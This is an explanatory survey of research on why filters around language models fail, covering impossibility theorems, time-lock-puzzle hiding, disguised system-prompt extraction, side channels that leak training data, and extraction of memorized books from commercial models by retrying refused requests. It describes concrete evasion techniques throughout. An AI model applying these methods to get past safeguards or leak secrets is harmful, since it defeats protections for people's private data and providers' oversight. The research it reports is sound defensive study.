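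A bigger gap is that the filter in the proof never checks the request. A filter that does could block anyone who asks for phone numbers as letter counts, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover such a filter. But the user can also disguise the request, by sending scrambled text with a program that unscrambles it and then scrambles the answer. In general, a filter can find out what such a program does only by running it. With standard encryption methods, the user and the model could even agree on a secret key while the filter reads every message between them. But the provider runs the model, so it can look for the key in the model's working. It can also block all conversations that look encrypted, which would inconvenience few people but would miss answers hidden in ordinary-looking text, such as the sentence about birds.

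Removal works better against disguises, because a model that never learned Susan's number has nothing to encode.

### Forbidden answers from permitted pieces

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no cipher. A keylogger is a program that secretly records what someone types. A user who wants to spread one can use three separate conversations to request an e-mail inviting the recipient to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that e-mails a file to a server. Each output has ordinary uses, so a filter that checks one output at a time is likely to pass all three. The outsider who worked out Emma's salary from two totals exploited the same weakness.

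In the worst case, a user can extract a secret through a filter that permits only two outputs. Suppose the filter allows only "Yes" and "I can't help with that". The user asks the model to write Susan's number in binary and to reply "Yes" if the first binary digit is 1 and with the refusal if it is 0. He then opens a new conversation for each remaining digit. Any ten-digit number fits in 34 binary digits, so he has the whole number after 34 conversations. To prevent this by checking outputs alone, the provider would have to limit the model to one possible reply.

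The user must know how to assemble the pieces. This is trivial for a phone number, since he only has to put the digits in order. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent may not know which steps to ask about, and if he does, he already has a good part of the answer. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that outputs single letters. A user could assemble any forbidden text from those letters, but only if he already knew the text.

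Removal also helps less here than it does against disguises. Even if a developer removed every keylogger from the training data, the model would still know how to save a file and send an e-mail, because the developer wants it to have those skills.

A provider can reliably defend a model by restricting both requests and replies to a fixed list of approved templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]". It can then check every combination in advance, at least if the list is short. This could suit an e-mail assistant, but a general chatbot would no longer be able to answer open-ended requests.

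### Measuring what an attacker learns

If harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, checking whether any single answer is forbidden measures the wrong thing. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure what the attacker has learned by the end. They take a question with a known correct answer and compare the attacker's confidence in that answer before and after he talks to the model:

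**leakage = p_after · log( p_after / p_before )**

The factor in front makes the measure larger when the attacker's final confidence is high. A rise from 10 to 90 percent and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent both multiply the attacker's confidence by nine, but the measure is a hundred times as large for the first.

In their experiment, Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had flagged as unsafe. They used the same classifier to filter requests to the model under attack and its answers. The attacker, a smaller language model, broke each question into innocent-looking subquestions, collected the answers and then chose one of the options. The researchers compared this with a conventional jailbreak, in which the smaller model kept rewriting its prompt to get a direct answer past the filters.

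With the small model Mistral-7B as the attacker, subquestions leaked an average of 0.95 on biology and the jailbreak leaked 0.43. If the logarithms are natural, an attacker who starts out considering four options equally likely scores 0.95 by reaching 81 percent confidence and 0.43 by reaching 55 percent. With a small Llama model as the attacker, the figures were 0.59 and 0.28. The differences on chemistry were smaller, and Mistral's could have been due to chance. The subquestions also triggered the classifier less often. With Llama as the attacker, they triggered it only about three times per hundred attacks on biology questions, although each attack typically involved six exchanges.

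These numbers show that a filter can pass nearly everything it checks and still let an attacker learn the answer. They do not measure how dangerous that is, because choosing the right option is much easier than making a pathogen, and the baseline was the small model's own knowledge rather than what a person could find with a search engine.

Glukhov and colleagues compare their approach to the move from deleting names to differential privacy, and their guarantee resembles a privacy budget. If a filter limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. One filter that meets the per-answer limit returns the model's answer with some probability and otherwise returns nothing. That probability is ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing question anyone could ask.

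Suppose the most revealing question leaks 1 and the provider allows a total leak of 0.1 over a hundred questions. Then ε is 0.001, even without the extra term, and the filter returns only one answer in a thousand, which reduces what honest users learn in the same proportion. Glukhov and colleagues prove that every filter with this kind of guarantee also limits what honest users can learn, especially about subjects close to the forbidden one.

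No provider would run a chatbot like that. The guarantee is also stricter than most providers need, because it covers the worst question and the worst attacker. A provider could limit the guarantee to a few dangerous subjects, but it would still need to know how much the most revealing question leaks, which is impractical to calculate for a real model.

### When a perfect filter exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask whether a filter can enforce, without any mistakes, a provider's precise rule sorting all possible outputs into forbidden and permitted ones. They assume that the reader's ability to decode or combine outputs does not matter.

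They call a filter a guard. It is a program that receives a prompt and an output and always reaches a verdict, pass or block. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They also assume that the model can produce every finite string of characters in response to some prompt. Then:

**An exact guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable.**

A rule is decidable if some program can take any output, always finish, and correctly report whether the rule forbids it. An exact guard can exist only if the rule is decidable, in which case the provider can use that program as the guard. This is because anyone with an exact guard can use it to decide whether the rule forbids a given string. They can run the model on one prompt after another, with every possible set of random choices, until it produces the string, and then give the prompt and the string to the guard.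 The search always ends because the model can produce every string.

Every guard for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would turn it into a program that decides the rule. A guard that blocks every forbidden output can err only by blocking permitted ones, so it must block infinitely many of them. A guard that makes random choices will still be wrong at least half the time on some output.

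Many rules about what a program does are undecidable. Suppose a provider wants a filter that blocks every program that would ever delete the user's files and passes all others. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can write a new program that simulates it harmlessly and deletes the files if the simulation stops. The new program deletes the files exactly when the original stops, so the filter would do what Turing proved impossible. By a similar argument, no filter can block all false statements of arithmetic and pass all true ones.

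Amer and colleagues also list cases in which exact enforcement is possible:

- **Fixed phrases.** A program can scan any output for a list of banned strings. A rule against "555-123-4567" is therefore enforceable without error, but it permits the sentence about birds.
- **Outputs of limited length.** There are only finitely many of these, so a table of correct verdicts exists. For outputs of 1,000 characters from a set of 100, it would have 10^2000 entries. Some rules allow a much shorter method, but no general procedure can produce a correct guard from the length limit alone.
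- **Programs that must finish within a known number of steps.** The guard can run them and see what they do.
- **Actions that a monitor can intercept.** A monitor that observes each action of a running program can stop the program just before it deletes a file. It doesn't have to predict anything from the program's text. The provider must be able to list the harmful actions, observe every one and stop it in time.

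Every deployed model has a length limit, so strictly speaking the theorem does not rule out a perfect filter for any of them. Amer and colleagues explain that this does not contradict Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, which holds for outputs of limited length, because the two theorems concern different kinds of rule. Amer and colleagues use a fixed list of forbidden outputs, while in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem what is forbidden depends on what the reader can decode.

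Interception is the most useful exception in practice, but mainly for models that take actions, such as running commands on a computer. It helps less when the information itself is harmful. A monitor can stop a program from sending any e-mail, but to stop only e-mails that contain Susan's number in disguise, it has to judge the text, which is the original problem.

### Hiding a request in a time-lock puzzle

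A rule may be decidable and still take too long to check. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to build inputs and outputs that filters with limited computing time cannot assess.

Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. It is a problem that someone can create quickly but that others can solve only by a long calculation, even with many computers. The creator chooses two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

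**r^(2^t) mod n**

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver who knows only n, r and t has to square r, take the remainder, square the result, and so on t times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help much.

The creator knows p and q, which allow a shortcut. Take p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000. A solver would square a million times. The creator first divides the exponent 2^1,000,000 by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which leaves 16, and then divides 2^16 by 55, which leaves the solution, 31. (With such small numbers the solver would soon notice the remainders repeating. With primes hundreds of digits long, this does not help.)

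An attacker can use such a puzzle to get a forbidden request past an input filter:

1. He creates a puzzle and encrypts the request with a key derived from the solution. To anyone who has not solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. He has a simple language model write an innocent prompt, perhaps a question about gardening. Such a model uses random numbers to choose its words, and he supplies the disguised digits instead. The text reads like any other question about gardening.
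3. The model under attack works back from the word choices to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The input filter would have to solve the puzzle to find the request. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that an attacker can exploit in this way, and that no filter running much faster than that model can reliably tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

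The theorem assumes that the filter runs faster than the model, because a provider with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model. That is reasonable for screening millions of prompts, but a provider could spend more time on a few suspicious ones. The theorem also does not cover output filters. Once the model has decrypted the request, it answers in plain text, and a second filter can check the answer.

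Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters allows the filter more computing time than the model, but it defines harm in an unusual way. A function called a harmfulness oracle scores each output by its consequences in the world, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Ball and colleagues construct a model that hides harmful messages in ordinary-looking outputs, locked in puzzles that would take any practical filter too long to solve. They also construct an oracle that solves the puzzles and scores the outputs by the messages inside. No practical filter can distinguish these outputs from safe ones.

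This result is much less worrying for secrets like Susan's number. A thief gains nothing from an answer that would take him more than a lifetime to decode. If he has a key that decodes it at once, the attack is the disguise that Glukhov and colleagues already described. Ball and colleagues have in mind harms that appear only when someone acts on an output, such as a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers. Such plans may well be hard to judge, but the theorem does not show that judging them is as hard as solving a time-lock puzzle.

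Ball and colleagues concede that their models behave in a contrived way. No developer would train a chatbot to look for instructions in the word choices of gardening questions. If an attacker explained the method to an ordinary chatbot, the filter could find the explanation in the prompt. They argue, however, that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network using a weakness that people had considered theoretical. That is a good reason not to dismiss the construction, but weak evidence that anyone will build it. The theorem is most relevant to a company that puts a filter around a model from a supplier it does not trust, because the supplier could have trained the model to decode such instructions.

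A filter could rewrite prompts instead of just blocking them, and paraphrasing the gardening question would scramble the hidden digits. Ball and colleagues prove that rewriting can fail too, if there are watermarks that survive the same kind of rewriting. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that identifies its text. They acknowledge that no watermark has yet been fully proved durable.

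They conclude from this that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that its developer must work on the model's internals. The theorems support only the narrower conclusion that no method of building outside filters works for every possible model. They don't rule out a good filter for a particular model, especially one whose internal workings the provider can read.

### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

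The theorems of Ball and colleagues depend on cryptography, unlike those of Glukhov and colleagues and of Amer and colleagues. AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in the autumn of 2026.

The time-lock puzzle is secure only if nobody can find the primes p and q from n. Anyone who found them, including the filter, could use the creator's shortcut. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the same difficulty. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents had found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit numbers, but that numbers of 2048 bits or more remained secure. A puzzle's creator can guard against this attack by choosing larger primes.

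A later announcement leaves more doubt about RSA. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but RSA may be one of them, because they called for a faster move to newer standards that rest on different mathematics and will replace RSA, among other methods. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, had described claims that RSA was broken as false, but the article appeared four days before the announcement and concerned other findings. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, confirms that the unpublished findings were separate and does not think anyone has cracked current encryption.

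The findings that Martin covered were about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers can also build time-lock puzzles from lattice problems. Anthropic had published a new quantum attack on lattices with extra structure, but Martin estimated that using it on current standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the results contained no better attack with ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on lattices without that structure. Puzzles based on lattices without the extra structure therefore still look safe, but Ball and colleagues have not extended their proof to these puzzles. The proof requires puzzles that look like random digits, and they left open whether lattice puzzles can do so.

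Nobody has publicly refuted the assumption behind the two main theorems, but it is less certain than when Ball and colleagues made it. If it fails, their versions of the input-filter theorem that use ordinary encryption instead of puzzles still hold. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. This version assumes only that some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse, and hiding a single request requires no unproved assumption. It also defeats filters with far more computing time. But the model has to cooperate with the attacker, which makes this version even more contrived.

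### Average errors and determined attackers

These theorems rule out a perfect filter, which few providers ever expected, but they leave open whether a good filter is good enough. Amer and colleagues show that their own theorem gives no reason to think a good filter is inadequate. Some finite list covers all but one in a million of the outputs that a model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on that list never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks less than one output in a million. Such a guard exists for every rule, decidable or not, although no general method can build it.

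The theorem therefore sets no minimum for the average error rate, and neither do the others. The mistakes that Amer and colleagues prove inevitable could all be on outputs so long and strange that no user will ever see them. Dinur and Nissim's theorem about databases, by contrast, relates the size of the errors in a system's answers to the number of secrets an attacker recovers.

An attacker, however, looks for strange outputs on purpose. Amer and colleagues express this as a simple bound. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least damage that such an output does. Then the expected damage per use is at least

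**α · σ · λ**

however low the average error rate is. If one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, one attacker in ten succeeds, and each success does at least $10 million of damage, the expected damage is at least $10 per use. For a leaked phone number, with damage of perhaps $1,000, it would be a tenth of a cent. The same filter can be good enough for one secret and far too weak for another.

The theorems don't give a value of σ for any real chatbot. Researchers have to measure it by attacking the filter, and a low result applies only to the attacks they tried. Amer and colleagues therefore advise against rules of the form "the system must never output X" when X depends on meaning or effect. They recommend rules that specify an acceptable error rate for a given kind of use and attacker. They also want providers to consider the harm that blocking too much can do, for example by withholding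 a warning or a remedy.

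## Controlled experiments with filters that should have worked

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial filter blocks or whether an answer that gets through is genuine, so it is hard for them to tell how often attackers get past it. Several research groups have avoided this problem by building or choosing the filter themselves and putting known material behind it. Their filters mostly worked as designed, but the material often got through anyway in a slightly different form.

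### How MemFree blocks exact copies

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter called MemFree to stop language models from copying their training data. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The researchers chose n = 10 because shorter runs include many common phrases and longer ones miss short copied passages.

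1. Before anyone uses the model, a program goes through the training data and records every 10-gram that occurs at least ten times. Models are most likely to memorize repeated text.
2. While writing, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, as usual.
3. MemFree attaches the likeliest token to the nine before it and checks whether the resulting 10-gram is in the record.
4. If it is, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and tries the next likeliest. Otherwise the model writes the token and moves on.

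The record has to be small and fast, because MemFree consults it at every token. Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Seven fixed formulas each turn a 10-gram into a position in the row, and the program records the 10-gram by setting the bits at those seven positions to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the seven positions again and reports a match if all seven bits are 1. Bits never go back to 0, so a recorded 10-gram always produces a match. But other entries may happen to have set all seven bits for a 10-gram that is not in the record, which causes a false alarm. For N recorded 10-grams and a false-alarm rate p, the row needs

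**m = −N · ln(p) / (ln 2)²**

bits. At a rate of 1 percent, this is fewer than ten bits per entry. The filter for 800 gigabytes of training text took up only 1.6 gigabytes.

The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models with public training data. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from that data and compared the next 50 tokens the models produced with the original. The largest model, which has six billion weights, continued more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four each occurred fewer than ten times in the data, so they were not in the filter's record.

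MemFree also interfered with legitimate text. In a standard collection of US bill summaries, 89 percent contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often part of the name of a law. The figure was 87 percent for a collection of scientific paper summaries, though most of those blocks were probably accidental, since only 1.4 percent of the 10-grams matched, little more than the filter's false-alarm rate. A block only forces the model to choose another word, but that word may be wrong in the name of a law.

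### Near-copies and the Copilot filter

After MemFree changes a token, the model often returns to the original passage because it is still in the weights. Most outputs needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens. MemFree made outputs less similar to the originals on average, but some still differed only in details such as a misspelling, a punctuation mark or an "&" in place of "and".

Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. They called anything above 0.75 approximate memorization, but cautioned that this threshold could count too many passages or too few. In models without a filter, they found up to twice as many approximate copies as exact ones, so a filter that looks only for exact copies could miss up to half of the memorized passages.

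A near-copy of a novel is about as useful to a reader as an exact one. Changing a digit in Susan's phone number protects her, but replacing a hyphen with a space does not. The number is also shorter than ten tokens, so the model could write it after words that never preceded it in the training data, and no 10-gram would match that data.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, already had an optional filter of this kind, which blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues tried to get Copilot to reproduce a famous function from the video game Quake that quickly approximates one divided by a square root. Copilot stopped when they typed the original opening lines, but it wrote out the entire function as a comment when they put a comment mark in front of each line. It also completed the function when they gave the variables French names, such as "nombre"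 for "number", which a French programmer might do without intending to evade a filter.

### Retests on newer models

These experiments used models now several generations old, but newer ones show the same gap between exact and approximate copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a model is to reproduce the next 50 tokens of a passage with at most five edits. It counts a passage as extractable if that probability is at least one in a thousand. For OLMo 2 32B, 1.42 percent of passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data were extractable as exact copies, and 2.57 percent were extractable when near-copies counted too. The rates for articles written after the model's training were near zero.

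Near-copies also became more common as models grew. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby* and found 76 passages that could be extracted only as near-copies from the 7-billion-weight model, and 1,606 from the 70-billion-weight model. For 80 percent of those 1,606 passages, the sampling method they used could not produce the exact text, so a filter against exact copies would have had nothing to block.

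In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) retested MemFree on three newer models, using excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They measured how much more each model copied than each of two "safe" models trained only on openly licensed text, and how much of that difference a filter eliminated. MemFree eliminated three quarters of it in only one of the six pairings. The test may have put MemFree at a disadvantage, because it checked outputs against one retrieved passage per prompt instead of the whole training set.

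He and colleagues' own method reached that mark in all six pairings. It runs the original model and the safe model together and mixes their probabilities for each next token. If p is the resulting distribution over whole texts and p_safe is the safe model's, the method guarantees

**D(p ‖ p_safe) ≤ K**

where D measures how far the first distribution departs from the second, and K is a budget that the provider chooses. In the pairing where MemFree also reached the mark, 53 percent of the claims in biographies written with the new method were correct, compared with 37 percent for MemFree.

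This method is still masking, but like the test for removal, it uses a model that never trained on the material as its reference. It can therefore suppress near-copies that don't match anything on a list. The guarantee covers an average over possible outputs, so an occasional copy can still appear. The provider also needs a safe model to run alongside the original.

### Secret system prompts and the effect of capability

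Companies often put confidential material in a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tried to extract known system prompts through a strict output filter. The filter returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. It stopped every plain request, such as "Repeat all sentences in our conversation", on all three models tested, including GPT-4.

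They then asked for a disguised version of the prompt, either with a special symbol between the words or in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. They tested this on three other models and counted an extraction as successful if it recovered at least 90 percent of the prompt. The table shows averages over three collections of prompts.

| Model | Prompts extracted without the filter | Prompts extracted in disguise, through the filter |
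|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion weights | 68% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna, 33 billion weights | 94% | 35% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 95% | 72% |

None of the three could use the cipher effectively, so most of the successes came from the symbols. Zhang and colleagues inferred that filters become weaker as models become more capable, because a better model can follow more kinds of instructions for disguising its answer.

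Three models are not much evidence for a trend, especially since they came from different developers and differed in training as well as size. But Ippolito and colleagues' tests of GPT-3 suggest the same trend. They gave two versions of the model the openings of 42 software licenses with all the spaces doubled. The original version continued 8 of them nearly word for word, and the later version did so for 25. The two were reportedly the same size, so the difference probably came from training.

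In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result. They put three secrets, such as an access code, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far more capable than Llama 2. Their filter blocked any reply containing strings from that prompt. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attempts by an attacking model, which rewrote its most successful requests after each round.

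But the researchers counted a leak only if a reply contained one of the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the prompt, which is almost the same check as the filter. A secret with a symbol between its letters would have passed the filter and scored zero. The attacking model built on its highest-scoring requests, so the scoring also steered it away from asking for disguised secrets. The result therefore doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' inference.

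In Deep and colleagues' more informative comparison with other defenses, every defense that relied on a model to recognize attacks or keep the secret failed within 300 rounds of ten attempts each. Instructions alone are particularly weak. In *Just Ask* (2026), telling four leading models not to reveal their system prompts made the extracted text only 6 percent less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues went further and doubted that any filter could prevent extraction as models improve. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because its filter checked for five shared words, and that check doesn't improve with the model. A provider could also use a better model as the filter. Still, the proof that disguised answers can escape any filter that checks only outputs gives some reason for their doubt.

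### Reading the training data from the filter

A filter built from the training data can reveal that data by what it blocks, as in the example of Susan's number. If a perfect filter lets a sequence through, that sequence was not in the data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, found a way to show that a sequence is in the data. To test for ABCD, they prompt the model with "ABCD ABCD ABCD ABC". Any capable model will continue this pattern with D. If the filtered model doesn't, the filter has almost certainly intervened because ABCD is in the data.

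They used Copilot's filter to find out when GitHub had last collected training data. They chose a popular public project and tested code added to it on different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could still produce all the code they tested from after October 2021, so GitHub had probably stopped collecting at about that time.

In another experiment, the researchers added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to a Bloom filter around GPT-Neo. They started from the standard first line of a key file, found the next token that the filter blocked, added it to the text and repeated the process. Nobody could guess a whole key at once, but the filter's blocking let them confirm each token separately. They recovered about 90 percent of the keys, using about 340,000 queries on average.

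The models had never trained on these keys, which were only in the filter, so removing knowledge from the models would not have protected the keys. Training with differential privacy would not have protected them either, because it has no effect on a filter built from the same data in a separate step. A filter like MemFree that records only repeated text would not contain a key that occurs once, so it could neither reveal nor block that key.

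### A secret word in the theme of a story

All these attackers tried to recover particular strings. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether a secret can affect a model's writing without appearing in it. They gave seven leading models a secret word, such as "violin", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

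No story contained its secret word, so a filter searching for the word would have passed them all. One story written with the secret "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". The reader still chose correctly 64 to 79 percent of the time for five of the seven models, and slightly less than half the time for the other two, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme and image connected with the word. Most of them went so far in the opposite direction that the reader usually picked the wrong story. With the secret "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. For GPT-5.4 the reader was right only 9 percent of the time, so reversing its choices would have been right 91 percent of the time. But when the reader had to name the word without being given a choice, it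 succeeded within 20 guesses for only 2 of 210 stories, down from 45 with the earlier instruction.

Short jokes leaked nothing measurable. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and a text that doesn't vary with the secret can't reveal it. Stories require many choices of setting, character and event, and the secret can influence each of them. Larger models also leaked more in their stories. The reader did no better than chance on stories by Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, but was right 84 percent of the time on stories by one with 70 billion.

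These secrets were single words, many with obvious associations, and they were in the prompt instead of the weights. A phone number has no setting or mood that could show up in a story, so the results are more worrying for secrets with a subject, such as a planned merger, if someone asks the model to write freely with the plan in its prompt.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

In some ways these experiments make attacks look easier than they are. The memorization tests gave each model the exact opening of a passage. Someone who has read a novel can supply that, but a stranger looking for someone's medical records probably can't. The researchers also knew the right answer, whereas a real attacker has to tell a real secret from one the model made up.

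Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can often tell whether an extracted system prompt is real or invented. Invented prompts tend to vary between requests, so they asked for the prompt in many different wordings and used a small model to judge how well the answers agreed. Its confident judgments were right more than 90 percent of the time for all but the weakest of the models they report. They also extracted Claude 3's system prompt by asking for it in other languages, and the result closely matched an already public version.

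Query limits would probably stop the attack on the cryptographic keys, which takes hundreds of thousands of requests, but not the trick of asking the model to put a symbol between words, which takes only one. The provider can block that trick once it learns of it, so an attack that succeeds in an experiment may not work on a commercial service today.

Nearly all the filters in these experiments matched strings, while many commercial services also use classifiers that assess what a text means. A classifier might recognize the Quake function even with French variable names. Deep and colleagues, however, tested an input filter that combined a list of suspicious phrases with a language model screening for attacks. Their attacking model got past it in round 39, sooner than it defeated any other defense in the extended test.

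## Memorized books recovered from commercial models

A researcher who attacks a commercial model usually doesn't know its filters or training data, and has to work out from the outputs alone whether a text came from the weights. Researchers developed the methods for doing this before chatbots, on language models without safeguards.

### From fragments to whole books

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a large number of texts with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 to which it gave a surprisingly high probability, for example compared with a smaller model. An ordinary sentence may be probable under any model, but a string of random characters should be probable only under a model trained on it. OpenAI checked the selected texts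 against the training data and confirmed 604 as memorized, including 16 with the contact details of private individuals. One memorized string of 87 random characters occurred ten times in a single document and in no others.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to answer like an assistant. When they gave it random snippets to continue, 0.02 percent of its output belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the web, compared with 0.85 percent for a sibling model with less chat training. But a repetitive prompt made ChatGPT drop its chat style and write text like its training data. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 memorized passages, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of web text. They also checked outputs for real personal information and found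 it in about 17 percent of them.

Nasr and colleagues also measured how much memorized text the chat training had hidden. They took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced, gave it the beginning of each, and asked for the next 50 tokens. ChatGPT got them exactly right in 3.5 percent of cases, and the sibling model in 75 percent. ChatGPT had already written out all of these passages under the repetitive prompt, so a developer who relied on the ordinary test would have missed over 90 percent of them. The repetitive prompt did not work on any other commercial model that the researchers tried, and OpenAI worked with them to mitigate the problem.

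The longest passage recovered from ChatGPT was a little over 4,000 characters. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues tried to recover entire books, testing 50 of them on 17 open-weight models. They recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, by supplying only a short piece of its text. But they had the weights, so they could search systematically for the most probable continuation, and no filter blocked the output.

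### Thirteen books and four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover memorized books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, using only the access any paying customer has. They chose thirteen books, mostly ones that Llama had memorized. Eleven were still in copyright in the United States.

The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok did so. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until the model complied or they had sent 10,000. Once a model had continued the opening roughly correctly, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until it refused, reached the end of the book or used up the budget.

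The outputs contained small errors, and models sometimes wandered off into their own version of the story. Ahmed and colleagues therefore needed a measure that tolerates a wrong word but ignores chance resemblance:

1. A program finds the runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order.
2. It joins runs that are at most two words apart, then discards everything shorter than 20 words.
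3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discards everything shorter than 100 words.
4. It counts the matching words in the passages that are left and divides by the length of the book.

The result is the near-verbatim recall:

**recall = matching words in long passages ÷ words in the book**

This measure gives a low estimate because it leaves out short passages and passages in the wrong order. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue even its opening.

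These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

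Claude also produced more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but these were exceptions. Most attempts on books in copyright recovered 10 percent or less, and for *The Duchess War* the first step failed on all four models. Low percentages can still represent a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4 percent of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3 percent of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700.

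### How much the safeguards mattered

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of providers. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, and each figure comes from a single run. A low score may mean that a model's safeguards are good, that it memorized little of the book, or that the researchers chose poor settings.

Claude's refusals made the attack take more work to start, but once the researchers got past them, Claude wrote out more of the book than the two models that had never refused. After several rounds, Gemini's output filter began returning empty replies with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers were able to continue after changing some settings and rewording their request.

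GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models that regularly refused again later. With *Harry Potter*, it stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers then attacked each chapter separately, supplying its first sentence and retrying after refusals, because GPT-4.1 sometimes complied with a request it had turned down earlier. This extracted more of the memorized text, so the 4.0 percent recovered by one attack understates how much the weights held.

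Safeguards can clearly matter a great deal, since repeated refusals kept most of the book from an attacker willing to send thousands of requests. That protection may be enough for a publisher, because a paperback costs far less than the $120 spent on Claude's copy. But it depended on the attacker giving up, and most secrets fit into 3,200 words, so it would be inadequate for them.

The providers also could have repaired their systems faster. The researchers informed all four in September 2025, and 90 days later the procedure still worked on some systems. All four models are now more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well providers protect books today.

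### Fine-tuning on plot summaries

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, got around refusals without a jailbreak. They cut novels into passages of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each passage, and fine-tuned models to turn the summaries back into the original text. A company building a writing assistant might fine-tune a model in much the same way. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned models summaries of passages from books left out of the fine-tuning data, and collected 100 answers to each summary.

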